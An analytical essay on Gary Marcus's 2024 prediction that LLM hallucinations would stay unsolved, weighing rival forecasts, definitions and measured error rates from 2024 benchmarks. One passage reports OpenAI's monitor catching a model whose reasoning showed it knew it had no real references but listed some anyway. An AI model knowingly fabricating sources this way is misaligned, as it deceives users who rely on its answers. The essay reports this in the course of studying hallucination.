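# Gary Marcus's 2024 prediction that LLM hallucinations would remain unsolved

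## The March 2024 prediction, the forecasts it opposed and Marcus's grade

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, an emeritus professor at New York University and the founder of Geometric.AI. He is among the best-known critics of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In March 2024 he posted seven predictions about LLMs for that year, including "No robust solution to hallucinations". At the turn of 2025 he graded all seven as essentially correct.

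An LLM learns from a very large amount of text to produce its own, one likely word after another. A hallucination is a plausible statement by an LLM that is false or that its source text does not support. (Marcus prefers the term "confabulation".) Hallucinations are linked to this way of producing text. Daniela Amodei, president of the AI developer Anthropic, told O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will …*, that models are "really just sort of designed to predict the next word", and that they will get it wrong at some rate.

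Marcus gives an example from late 2024 in *ChatGPT at age two*. A reader had sent him a long conversation with ChatGPT about film reviews. Asked about the critic Mark Kermode, ChatGPT invented a "career misstep" in which Kermode had reviewed a film without seeing it and had since reflected on the irony. When the reader asked for a link to the review, ChatGPT apologized and admitted that no such review existed.

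The story was detailed and fluent, and only the request for a link exposed it as false. Because false sentences look like true ones, a user has to check all of them or trust all of them, so hallucinations matter more than their number alone would suggest. Some users have filed legal briefs with invented citations in court. Others ask about their health. In *Serious medical error from Perplexity's chatbot*, Marcus reports that a reader who had just had open-heart surgery asked an AI search engine whether he could sit and work at a computer. The answer mixed sound advice for heart patients with ordinary office stretches that could have damaged his healing breastbone.

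### The seven predictions

Marcus, in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, dates the list to a tweet of 10 March 2024 and treats it as the core of his forecasts for the year. Its items were these:

- "7-10 GPT-4 level models". GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model, then a year old.
- "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)".
- "Price wars" among the companies that sell access to models.
- "Very little moat for anyone", a moat being a lasting advantage over competitors.
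- "No robust solution to hallucinations".
- "Modest lasting corporate adoption", which leaves open how much adoption is modest and how long it must last.
- "Modest profits, split 7-10 ways".

The hallucination item is five words long and contains no date. Marcus treated the list as predictions for 2024, so the item's deadline was 31 December, a little under ten months away. He gave no probability, no error rate at which he would concede, and no test that could settle the matter in December.

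Marcus made the hallucination prediction in a tweet, which can't fairly be expected to set out terms as detailed as a contract's. He has been more precise when money was at stake. The day before he published his grade, he announced a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They listed ten tasks and agreed that Brundage would win if AI systems could perform eight of them by the end of 2027, as decided by a panel of judges. Marcus staked $2,000 against Brundage's $20,000, with all the money going to charity. The hallucination prediction has no comparable terms, so readers have to infer its meaning from what Marcus wrote around the same time.

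Marcus's post *Happy 1st Birthday, GPT-4*, written for the model's anniversary in mid-March, listed hallucinations first among the core problems that "have lingered". It also covered several of the tweet's other items at greater length: rival models converging on GPT-4's level, the lack of a huge moat, and coming price wars. Much of the tweet's list therefore extended trends that he thought were already visible.

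The second post reveals more about Marcus's method. In *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, he argued in April 2024 that progress had slowed since GPT-4. He plotted general ability over several generations of models, using scores on MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark, and on the *New York Times* word puzzle Connections. He plotted no data on hallucinations, but asked whether the problems he had warned about in 2022, "such as hallucinations and stupid errors", had been solved, and answered that they had not. His evidence was a press report on the industry's troubles and one bad exchange, sent to him by an acquaintance, with OpenAI's newest model.

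By "persisting" Marcus seems to have meant that new models still hallucinate in ordinary use, regardless of how often. On that reading, a single new example is enough to show that the problem remains, and a large fall in the hallucination rate would not by itself count against him. "Robust solution" may not have to be read so strictly.

Marcus expected no solution because of the design of LLMs rather than the state of the products. In *CONFIRMED*, he wrote in November 2024 that "there is no principled solution to hallucinations" in systems that work only with the statistics of language. He thought a trustworthy system would need explicit representations of facts and explicit tools for reasoning over them. This was an old position; in 2023 he wrote that he had been "griping about hallucination errors for 22 years" while other people kept promising that a fix was close.

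Marcus based an earlier, more careful forecast on the same reasoning. In September 2023, he said in GZERO Media's *Is it possible to create artificial intelligence that doesn't lie?* (2023) that GPT-5 would still hallucinate "if it's just a bigger version trained on more data", and that the same was true of GPT-6. That forecast didn't cover a GPT-5 that differed from GPT-4 in more than size and data, whatever its error rate. The March 2024 tweet has no such condition. As worded, it would have been false if any company had found a robust solution by any method, so it was the riskier claim, at least over the ten months it covered.

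### The forecasts on the other side

Marcus was answering people who had publicly predicted, sometimes with dates, that hallucinations would soon be solved. The boldest was Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the start-up Inflection AI, who wrote on X in June 2023 that LLM hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". According to Crovitz in *AI gets accurate*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied "Bet?", and Marcus said that he had already offered Suleyman a $25,000 bet and had heard nothing back.

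In a later post about what he called the fine print, Marcus reported that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" so that a model "still goofs 20% of the time". Marcus thought this absurd for anyone who supplies news, biography or medical information. He is the only source for the definition, and it is unclear what the 20% is a share of (perhaps all questions, or only the ones a model attempts to answer). If he reported it correctly, the two men could have bet $25,000 and both been right by their own definitions, because a model that made errors 15% of the time at the end of 2024 would have satisfied Suleyman's forecast without contradicting Marcus's.

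Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a vaguer forecast. In June 2023, a professor in Delhi who was trying to invent recipes with AI asked him about hallucinated ingredients. O'Brien reports that Altman said it would take "a year and a half, two years" to get the problem to "a much, much better place", which means between December 2024 and June 2025. He predicted only improvement, but added that by then people would no longer be talking about the problem.

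Marcus often mentions Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a member of Microsoft's board. In 2025 he told the news agency AFP, in an interview that ran as The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down*, that Hoffman had "bet me any amount of money that hallucinations would go away in three months". By his account, he offered $100,000 and Hoffman declined. Hoffman made a milder claim to *Time* magazine in September 2023, in an interview Marcus quotes at length. He said he would bet "any sum of money" that hallucinations could come down to the rate of a human expert "within months". Human experts make mistakes, so Hoffman was not promising that hallucinations would vanish, and he gave no three-month limit in the interview. His claim was still very confident, and about six months had passed by March 2024.

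Gordon Crovitz made his forecast for 2024 specifically, which makes it the closest match to Marcus's in timing. He is co-chief executive of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, and he predicted that 2024 would be the year when models "begin to stop" making things up. He knew how bad things were. When his colleagues tried to get ChatGPT and Google's Bard to repeat known falsehoods from NewsGuard's database, the two chatbots did so between 80% and 98% of the time. (That was a deliberate attempt to provoke errors and says little about the rate in normal use.)

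Crovitz based his optimism on commercial incentives. He argued that social media companies can profit from misinformation that keeps people scrolling, whereas AI companies want to license their models to businesses and governments that insist on accuracy. He also pointed to Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, which could draw on NewsGuard's ratings and its catalogue of false claims, and which often cited good sources on news topics as a result. Crovitz was presenting his own company's product as part of the solution. That doesn't make him wrong, but the example concerns news topics, where somebody has already checked the claims.

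The last of these forecasts came five weeks after the tweet. In April 2024, Raza Habib, the head of the London start-up Humanloop, told a conference that hallucinations were solvable, and when pressed for a date he said "within a year". Royle (2024), in *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*, reports his argument, the most technical of the group. Habib said that after the first stage of training, in which LLMs learn to predict text, they are "surprisingly well calibrated", meaning that their confidence in an answer tracks how likely it is to be true. He argued that a later stage, which trains the model on human preferences to make it easier to steer, undoes this calibration. In his view, the model's ability to gauge its own uncertainty is "kind of there already", and developers only have to find a way to keep it.

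Habib's claim about calibration, if correct, was a good reason to think that hallucinations could become much rarer, but he gave almost no reason to think it would take a year. His deadline fell in April 2025, so he and Marcus could both have been right.

That is true of most of these forecasts. Crovitz predicted only a beginning, and Altman only an improvement. Suleyman's claim appears to contradict the tweet, but perhaps not under the definition that Marcus attributed to him. Hoffman's contradicts it if expert-level accuracy counts as a robust solution. Still, the optimists were telling users and investors that they could soon stop worrying about hallucinations, and Marcus disagreed.

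He was not the only one. The linguist Emily Bender told O'Brien in 2023 that the problem "isn't fixable", because language models are built to make things up and are right only by chance. She expected better models to still fail, but in obscure cases where readers are less likely to notice. Even Shane Orlick, the president of the AI writing company Jasper, doubted that the models would ever be perfect, though he expected them to improve steadily.

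### The grade

In his review at the turn of 2025, Marcus wrote that all seven predictions were "pretty much right on the money". He allowed one possible asterisk for o3, a model that OpenAI had announced in December 2024 but not yet released to outsiders. The asterisk presumably applies to the prediction of no massive advance, since he did not connect o3 with hallucinations.

In the same post, Marcus admitted that he had been "flat out wrong" about investors and had underestimated their appetite for OpenAI. He claimed only partial credit for saying that 2024 would be the year of AI disillusionment. He saw no misses among the tweet's seven items, though other people have since graded several of them lower.

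Marcus graded his hallucination prediction in one sentence, writing that there is "still no robust solution". This repeats the prediction in the present tense. He cited no hallucination rate or benchmark, and he did not compare December's models with March's.

Marcus made his fuller case about five weeks earlier in *ChatGPT at age two*. He wrote that the industry had tried successively larger models and retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches relevant documents for the model to draw on. Apple had put the words "do not hallucinate" into its model's standing instructions. Marcus argued that none of this had eliminated the problem, and he cited the invented story about Kermode as proof. He also made a concession that the grade omits. Hallucinations "may have declined", he wrote, "but they certainly haven't vanished".

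Marcus repeated the prediction in his 25 forecasts for 2025, writing under the heading "High confidence" that hallucinations "will continue to haunt generative AI". That heading is the closest he came to giving the claim a probability in either year. The wording is looser than before, since it could hold true at almost any hallucination rate above zero.

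## What would count as a robust solution to hallucination

Marcus never defined "hallucination" or "robust solution", and whether he graded himself fairly depends on what those terms mean. Some definitions make his prediction almost certain to come true, while others make it a claim that somebody could have tested in December 2024.

### Two senses of hallucination

Researchers use "hallucination" both for false statements about the world and for departures from a text that the model should be following, such as an article it is summarizing. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a passage containing the claim that "water has a smell". A summary that describes water as odorless is true but unfaithful to the passage, while one that repeats the mistake is faithful but false.

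People also disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Bao and colleagues asked annotators, most of them specialists, to mark hallucinations in summaries by ten models. The labels had to include "benign" for additions that the source passage doesn't support but a reader might welcome, and "questionable" for cases that people may judge differently. When the annotators worked independently, their agreement was at times no better than chance. If specialists can't agree on which sentences are hallucinations, it would be hard to verify that a model never hallucinates.

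A method can fix one fault and leave the other. Giving a model a reliable document makes it depend less on what it remembers from training, but it can still misstate what the document says. Marcus's favorite examples are false statements about the world, like the film critic's invented misstep. But he doesn't distinguish between the two faults in his tweet, so a robust solution would presumably have to fix both.

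### Three readings of "robust solution"

On a strict reading, a robust solution leaves no hallucinations. By that standard, Marcus's prediction was nearly certain to come true, because hardly anyone expected a general-purpose chatbot to reach zero errors in ten months. Even Suleyman had forecast only that hallucinations would be "largely" eliminated.

On an engineering reading, a robust solution is a known method that keeps errors below a stated, tolerable rate across tasks, including hard ones. Doctors already think about the problem this way. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes the goal in clinical settings as "not elimination but risk reduction through layered safeguards". On this reading, the prediction could have turned out false, but testing it requires someone to specify the rate and the tasks first.

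Under the weak reading, a 20% error rate, the figure Marcus attributed to Suleyman, is good enough. Whether the prediction came true then depends on the task. The same model can have an error rate well below 20% when it summarizes short articles and far above 20% when it answers obscure trivia questions from memory.

Marcus clearly rejected the weak reading. He added, in the exchange Crovitz quotes, that if 20% was the best the big technology companies could do, the law should hold them responsible for all their errors. It is harder to tell which of the other two readings he had in mind, though his habit of treating single examples as proof fits the strict one.

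In most of his writing, however, Marcus complains about something more practical than a failure to reach zero hallucinations. *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* objects to "routine hallucinations", such as a chatbot's claim that he owns a pet chicken named Henrietta. In 2023 he argued that generative AI probably won't earn a trillion dollars a year if hallucinations aren't fixable. Businesses pay for imperfect products, so this argument makes most sense if "fixable" means fixable to a commercially useful standard. In the post where he graded the prediction, Marcus also wrote of factuality and other weak spots that "AI will presumably solve all of these someday", so he evidently had some attainable standard in mind.

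The engineering reading is therefore the fairest one. It also gives "robust" a distinct meaning, which is that a method keeps working when the questions get hard or unfamiliar. The prediction still lacks an error rate, and Marcus might dispute any rate that readers chose for him.

### Hard cases

The same ambiguity came up on the prediction market *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?* One trader asked whether the problem would count as fixed if only experts using adversarial prompts could still provoke hallucinations, or if models still made false statements but flagged them as uncertain.

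A model that refuses every question never hallucinates, so it satisfies the strict reading, but it is useless. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, concludes that the substantive question is coverage, meaning how many questions a system can answer without making errors. Any sensible reading needs to set a minimum for coverage. Otherwise a developer could meet any hallucination target by making the model refuse more questions.

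A model that is accurate only when it can search the web is a more realistic case. The tweet doesn't restrict the method, so search should count if it works, but it works only partly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that a model still has to guess or abstain when a search turns up no clear answer, and that search may not help with miscalculations. In ten separate trials, one leading model answered 2 or 3 when asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1. A model can also misreport what it finds, and the product that gave the heart patient dangerous advice was an AI search engine.

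Some software flags doubtful answers but doesn't correct them. The best-known example appeared in *Nature* in June 2024, within the ten months the prediction covered. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that a model without the relevant knowledge often gives a different answer each time it is asked the same question. For instance, when asked repeatedly about the target of a particular cancer drug, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one.

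Their method has three steps:

1. The software puts the same question to the model ten times, varying only the random seed.
2. A second language model compares the answers. If each of two answers implies the other, they go into the same cluster, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.
3. The software computes the entropy of the clusters, a measure of how widely the answers are spread over different meanings.

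In the simplest version, which gives every sampled answer equal weight, ten answers that all mean the same thing have an entropy of 0. An even split between two meanings gives about 0.69, and ten different meanings give about 2.3. A high value is a warning that the model may be making things up.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this with six models on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google queries and simple mathematics. Across the 30 combinations, the method's average AUROC was 0.790, meaning that it would rate a random incorrect answer as more doubtful than a random correct one about 79% of the time. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time, and ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, did so 69% of the time.

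This was a real advance, and the detector needed no examples of known errors to learn from. But it ranks about one pair in five in the wrong order. It also misses errors that a model makes consistently, such as a common misconception it learned, because ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero. The detector is therefore not a solution on the strict reading, but it could be part of one on the engineering reading if a system declined the flagged questions, made few enough errors on the rest and still answered most of what people asked.

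Suppose a model gets 1% of easy questions wrong and 50% of hard ones. If a tenth of the questions are hard, its overall error rate is 5.9%, and it passes Suleyman's test. If half of them are hard, the rate is 25.5%, and the same model fails. It fails the weak reading only when hard questions make up more than about 39% of the test, and whoever writes the test chooses that share. The engineering reading avoids this problem by requiring the method to work on hard tasks too, and this model fails it.

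### Why training produces errors

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, give the most informative answer to whether the strict reading is attainable. Their proof concerns base models, which are LLMs that have learned to predict text but haven't yet been trained as assistants. They show that a good base model will generate falsehoods even if every statement in its training text is true.

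A model could avoid errors under these conditions by answering "I don't know" to everything or by reciting training documents word for word. But such a model would predict new text poorly, and this stage of training rewards accurate prediction.

The proof links writing true statements to recognizing them. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements of the kind found in the training text and half are random plausible falsehoods. Any language model can take this test: we count an item as "judged valid" if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, which is one divided by the number of possible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

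$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err with the subscript "test" is the share of test items it misjudges. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements. For birthdays the ratio |V|/|E| is small, because each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the probability the model places on statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in real text.

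A model that misjudges a falsehood as valid gives it a substantial probability, and so will sometimes generate it. If the model misjudges true statements as invalid, it gives them too little probability, and if it is well calibrated, much of the remaining probability goes to falsehoods. Training pushes the calibration error δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

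A base model will make errors wherever it can't tell true from false. Birthdays are an example, since no pattern lets anyone work them out. Kalai and colleagues show that for arbitrary facts like these, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of training statements whose subject appears only once.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them (20%) concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in the text. After the theorem's corrections for chance and lucky guesses, a perfectly calibrated base model should get at least about 18% of birthday questions wrong, if the questions follow the same distribution as the training text.

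The model may well remember the birthdays it saw once, so the errors to expect are on those it never saw. The bound rests on an estimate, dating back to Alan Turing, that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample roughly equals the probability that the next item is new. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appeared only once, about a fifth of the questions will concern people whose birthdays the model never saw. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem, because the model can't learn from them which unfamiliar people it should decline to discuss.

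The bound doesn't explain every hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that models often invent book and article references, even though most publications appear many times online. They suggest that a neural network may be a worse place to store titles than a database.

### Why models guess, and how they could stop

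Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it is uncertain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a 10% chance of guessing a birthday correctly would score 0.1 points on average if it guesses and 0 if it abstains, so always guessing gives it the higher expected score. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for abstaining and the tenth gives at most partial credit.

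"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each test question state the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and abstaining scores zero, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. At 60% confidence, answering would lose 0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain.

The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the hallucination in real products comes from developers trying to raise test scores. The 2026 paper gives some evidence that the incentive matters. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% of all questions to about 9%, but correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the change, even though most users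 would probably prefer it.

Abstention is also why Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucinations are inevitable. They describe a system that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it gives up calibration in their sense, since its output no longer mirrors the text it learned from. This complicates Raza Habib's hope of preserving the calibration of base models. A model's estimate of its own uncertainty helps only if the model uses it to decline questions, rather than to produce guesses in realistic proportions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can abstain from those.

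### The argument that hallucination is inevitable

Two months before Marcus's tweet, *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. It defines a ground truth that assigns exactly one correct output to every possible input. Under its definition, a model hallucinates if, however much training it receives, it gives a different output for at least one input.

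The proof uses diagonalization. It lists all the models, at every stage of their training, and all possible questions. It then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than what model 1 answers, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than what model 2 answers, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. A variation makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

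The proof covers any computable model, but it fixes the models first and then constructs facts to contradict them. Real facts, such as a person's birthday, don't depend on a model's output. The proof therefore shows that no model can be right in every possible world, which is weaker than showing that every model must be wrong in ours. Xu and colleagues make the stronger claim too, and they support it with real tasks that can require more computing time than a model has. For example, listing every string of 30 letters that uses only A and B means writing out more than a billion strings, but a model could decline that request.

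Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also accept that their theorem doesn't apply to models that draw on outside knowledge, such as databases or search engines. The theorem also doesn't establish how often errors occur. A model can hallucinate on infinitely many questions that still make up a tiny share of what people ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) takes this position.

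The two results therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate for a calibrated base model, but later training can push the rate below that minimum. Xu and colleagues assume a model that must answer every question in a world constructed to make it fail, and they don't derive an error rate. Neither result shows that an assistant that can abstain must hallucinate.

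Even in theory, however, a program that never errs must abstain on some questions that do have answers. Imamura reaches this conclusion by applying a classical result from logic to systems that may answer "yes", "no" or abstain. If a consistent formal theory is rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply, no computer program can correctly answer "yes" for every statement that the theory proves and "no" for every statement that it refutes.

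A system can thus avoid hallucinations entirely if it is narrow or very cautious, but not if it has to answer everything. A fair test of the engineering reading has to report, for each task, the share of all questions the model gets wrong and the share it declines to answer.

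## Measured hallucination rates of 2024 models

Marcus graded his prediction without citing an error rate. Several groups measured how often 2024 models hallucinated, and their results vary widely. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model for most of that year, gave wrong answers to 61% of the questions on one test and hallucinated in 1.5% of its summaries on another.

### Questions answered from memory

The higher figure comes from closed-book questions, which a model must answer from what it learned in training, without search or documents. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of this kind. It has 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, each with a single undisputed answer.

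The question writers checked four OpenAI models' answers to each question and could keep it only if at least one answer was wrong. Most of the models were versions of GPT-4. A second person then answered each question independently, and Wei and colleagues dropped it if the two people disagreed. They estimate that about 3% of the remaining questions are faulty, for instance because reputable sources contradict each other.

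SimpleQA consists of questions that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, so its scores don't describe everyday use. This selection may also make comparisons with other companies' models slightly unfair to OpenAI's, although Anthropic's Claude models also scored low.

The table gives results for three leading models of 2024, including o1-preview, which writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all questions, and the last two are calculated from them.

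| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of attempted answers | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 61% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | 56% | 51% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | 53% | 84% |

People have used all three "wrong" columns as hallucination rates, and the choice changes which model looks best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the fewest wrong answers overall, because it declined about a third of the questions. Among attempted questions, o1-preview had the lowest error rate. The last column shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. GPT-4o's 98% means that it almost never declined a question, not that it was wrong 98% of the time.

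Models that declined some questions were still often wrong on the ones they answered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong in more than half of its attempts. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, declined 75% of the questions and got about 79% of the others wrong. If a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one, and declining earned zero, every model that Wei and colleagues tested would have scored lower than a program that declined every question.

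The results also allow a rough comparison between the time of the tweet and later in the year. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, got 36.9% of all questions wrong and 23.5% right, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, got 36.1% wrong and 28.9% right. The share of wrong answers fell more for OpenAI's models, from 60.8% for GPT-4o in the spring to 48.1% for o1-preview in the autumn.

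Wei and colleagues also tested whether the models' uncertainty tracked their errors. When they put the same question to o1-preview 100 times, the frequency of its most common answer roughly matched the chance that the answer was correct. This supports part of Raza Habib's argument that models already have a usable sense of their own uncertainty. But when asked to state their confidence as a percentage, the models consistently overstated it. o1-preview also attempted more than 90% of the questions but got fewer than half of them right.

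OpenAI's second closed-book test, PersonQA, consists of questions about people. In the o1 system card, the safety report released with the full model in December 2024, OpenAI (2024) reported hallucination rates of 30% for GPT-4o, 23% for o1-preview and 20% for o1. OpenAI describes PersonQA as a measure of accuracy on attempted answers, but these rates are evidently shares of all questions, because o1's correct answers (55%) and hallucinations (20%) add up to only 75%. As a share of attempts, o1's hallucination rate was about 27%.

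The same report also describes an automated monitor that OpenAI ran over the reasoning and answers from about 100,000 synthetic prompts. In 0.04% of cases, the monitor found that the model had made something up and that its written reasoning showed signs of this. Most of these cases involved requests for articles, books or websites that the model couldn't look up. In one, the reasoning indicated that the model had no way to find real references, but it produced a list of references anyway. The 0.04% excludes errors that the reasoning gave no sign of, so it is not an overall hallucination rate.

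Small differences between these scores mean little, because figures for the same model vary between reports. OpenAI's o1 report puts o1-preview's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA at 44%, about four points below the figure from Wei and colleagues. On PersonQA, o1's rate is 16% instead of 20% in a table that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes from OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*.

That table has a more striking result for o3, the model for which Marcus had allowed a possible asterisk. The version OpenAI released in April 2025 hallucinated on 33% of PersonQA questions, about twice o1's rate. This was partly because o3 attempted more questions, about 92% compared with o1's 63%, but it was also wrong in a larger share of its attempts, roughly 36% compared with 25%. Even so, o3 answered 59% of all questions correctly, up from 47% for o1.

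### Summaries of a given text

Models make far fewer errors in grounded tasks, where they only have to keep to a text they are given. Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, runs the best-known comparison. The company has each model summarize about a thousand short documents and publishes the share of summaries that contain a hallucination. At the end of 2024, the leading models had rates of about 1.3% to 1.5%, with GPT-4o at 1.5%.

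Vectara checks the summaries with a detector instead of human reviewers. The detector is a small language model trained to detect whether one text supports another. It scores each summary against its document from 0 to 1, and Vectara counts a summary as hallucinated if the score is below 0.5. The leaderboard therefore measures only faithfulness to the document.

On the same leaderboard, GPT-4o's measured hallucination rate fell from 3.7% in May 2024 to 1.5% about seven months later. Most of that drop probably came from the detector, which Vectara replaced with a new version in August. The published rates of older models also fell, from 3.0% to 1.8% for GPT-4 and from 3.5% to 1.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two models from 2023 and earlier are unlikely to have both become so much more faithful at the same time as their successor. GPT-4o's lower rate is therefore poor evidence of progress in 2024,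 even if the new detector was better.

The reliability of the 1.5% figure depends on how many hallucinations the detector misses. FaithBench, a collection of summaries with human labels compiled by Bao and colleagues, offers some evidence. Several of the researchers worked at Vectara, and the team took its material from Vectara's leaderboard. They chose passages with summaries that five popular detectors disagreed about, reasoning that software can already catch obvious hallucinations. Some passages were meant to cause errors, such as one that mixes facts about two unrelated people in the same profession.

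On these hard cases, 39% of GPT-4o's summaries contained unwanted hallucinations in Bao and colleagues' first version of October 2024, and 40% did in the enlarged version of 2025. An "unwanted" hallucination contradicts the passage or adds something untrue that the passage doesn't support. GPT-4o still had the lowest rate of the ten models. In the enlarged version, the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo had the second-lowest rate, 44%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate was 48%.

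The detectors did little better than chance. Bao and colleagues scored them by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hallucinated summaries that a detector catches and the share of acceptable ones that it passes, so guessing gives 50%. The best detector reached 62%, and the detector version that Vectara used for its leaderboard in late 2024 reached 55%. These scores are low partly because the researchers selected cases on which detectors disagreed. For most detectors, more than 70% of the errors were unwanted hallucinations that the detector had passed as faithful.

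That suggests Vectara's published rate was too low, and a rough calculation supports this. The enlarged FaithBench covers 75 passages, and people found unwanted hallucinations in GPT-4o's summaries of 30 of them. Thirty summaries are about 3% of a leaderboard with a thousand documents, so GPT-4o's true rate would be about twice the published 1.5% even if it had summarized every other document perfectly. This assumes that the researchers and the leaderboard used the same or similar summaries. A rate of 3% or 4% is still low, and far below any rate measured when GPT-4o answered from memory.

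### Legal research tools

Retrieval-augmented generation was the main commercial remedy for hallucinations in 2024. It supplies the model with relevant documents, which should let the model answer from them instead of from memory. Legal publishers sold it to lawyers, and LexisNexis advertised its linked citations as free of hallucinations.

In 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested three of these products with about 200 legal questions. Some questions were deliberately awkward, such as those that rested on a false premise. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, and GPT-4, without access to a legal database, on 43%.

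Retrieval reduced hallucinations, but a lawyer who used any of these products still had to check every answer. Of the two products with the lowest hallucination rate, Lexis+ AI answered about 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers or none to more than 60%.

These tools can fail at two stages. The software may retrieve a case that looks relevant but has since been overruled, or the model may misread a relevant case. A low error rate on Vectara's leaderboard is relevant only to the second stage, and only for short documents chosen in advance.

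### What the figures mean for the prediction

If "robust solution" is read strictly to mean zero hallucinations, Marcus was clearly right, because even the best models made some errors on the easiest of these tests.

On the engineering reading, whether hallucinations remained unsolved depends on what error rate is tolerable. A limit of 10% of all questions would be generous for legal or medical work. The leading models of 2024 were wrong on 36% to 61% of SimpleQA questions and on at least 16% of PersonQA questions. GPT-4o hallucinated in about 40% of its FaithBench summaries, and the best legal tools did so in 17% of their answers. Claude 3 Haiku declined three quarters of the SimpleQA questions and still got almost 20% of the full set wrong. All of these rates exceed 10%, and even 15%, so hallucinations remained unsolved by either limit.

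These tests are harder than ordinary use, and a typical ChatGPT user in 2024 probably saw a much lower hallucination rate. But the engineering reading also covers hard questions, so the results favor Marcus under that reading too.

The measured rates contradict Marcus's prediction only under the weak reading, which tolerates errors up to 20%, and they do so clearly only for easy summarization. GPT-4o was below 20% on that task whether its true rate was 1.5% or several times higher. The results for o1 on PersonQA and for the two better legal tools were close to 20%, and every leading model was far above it on SimpleQA. Whether hallucinations were "largely eliminated" by the end of 2024 therefore depends heavily on the task chosen.

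### Results since 2024

In November 2025 Vectara replaced its short documents with a harder set of several thousand articles, many much longer, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. GPT-4o's rate rose from 1.5% on the old set to just under 10% on the new one. Vectara had tested a version of the model from August 2024, so the increase reflects the change to documents more like those that professionals have to summarize.

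The most useful recent test for closed-book questions is AA-Omniscience, which covers fields including business, health, law and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, which means they gave only slightly more correct answers than wrong ones.

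A year later the best scores were much higher. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on the new version. It answered 58% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 11%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

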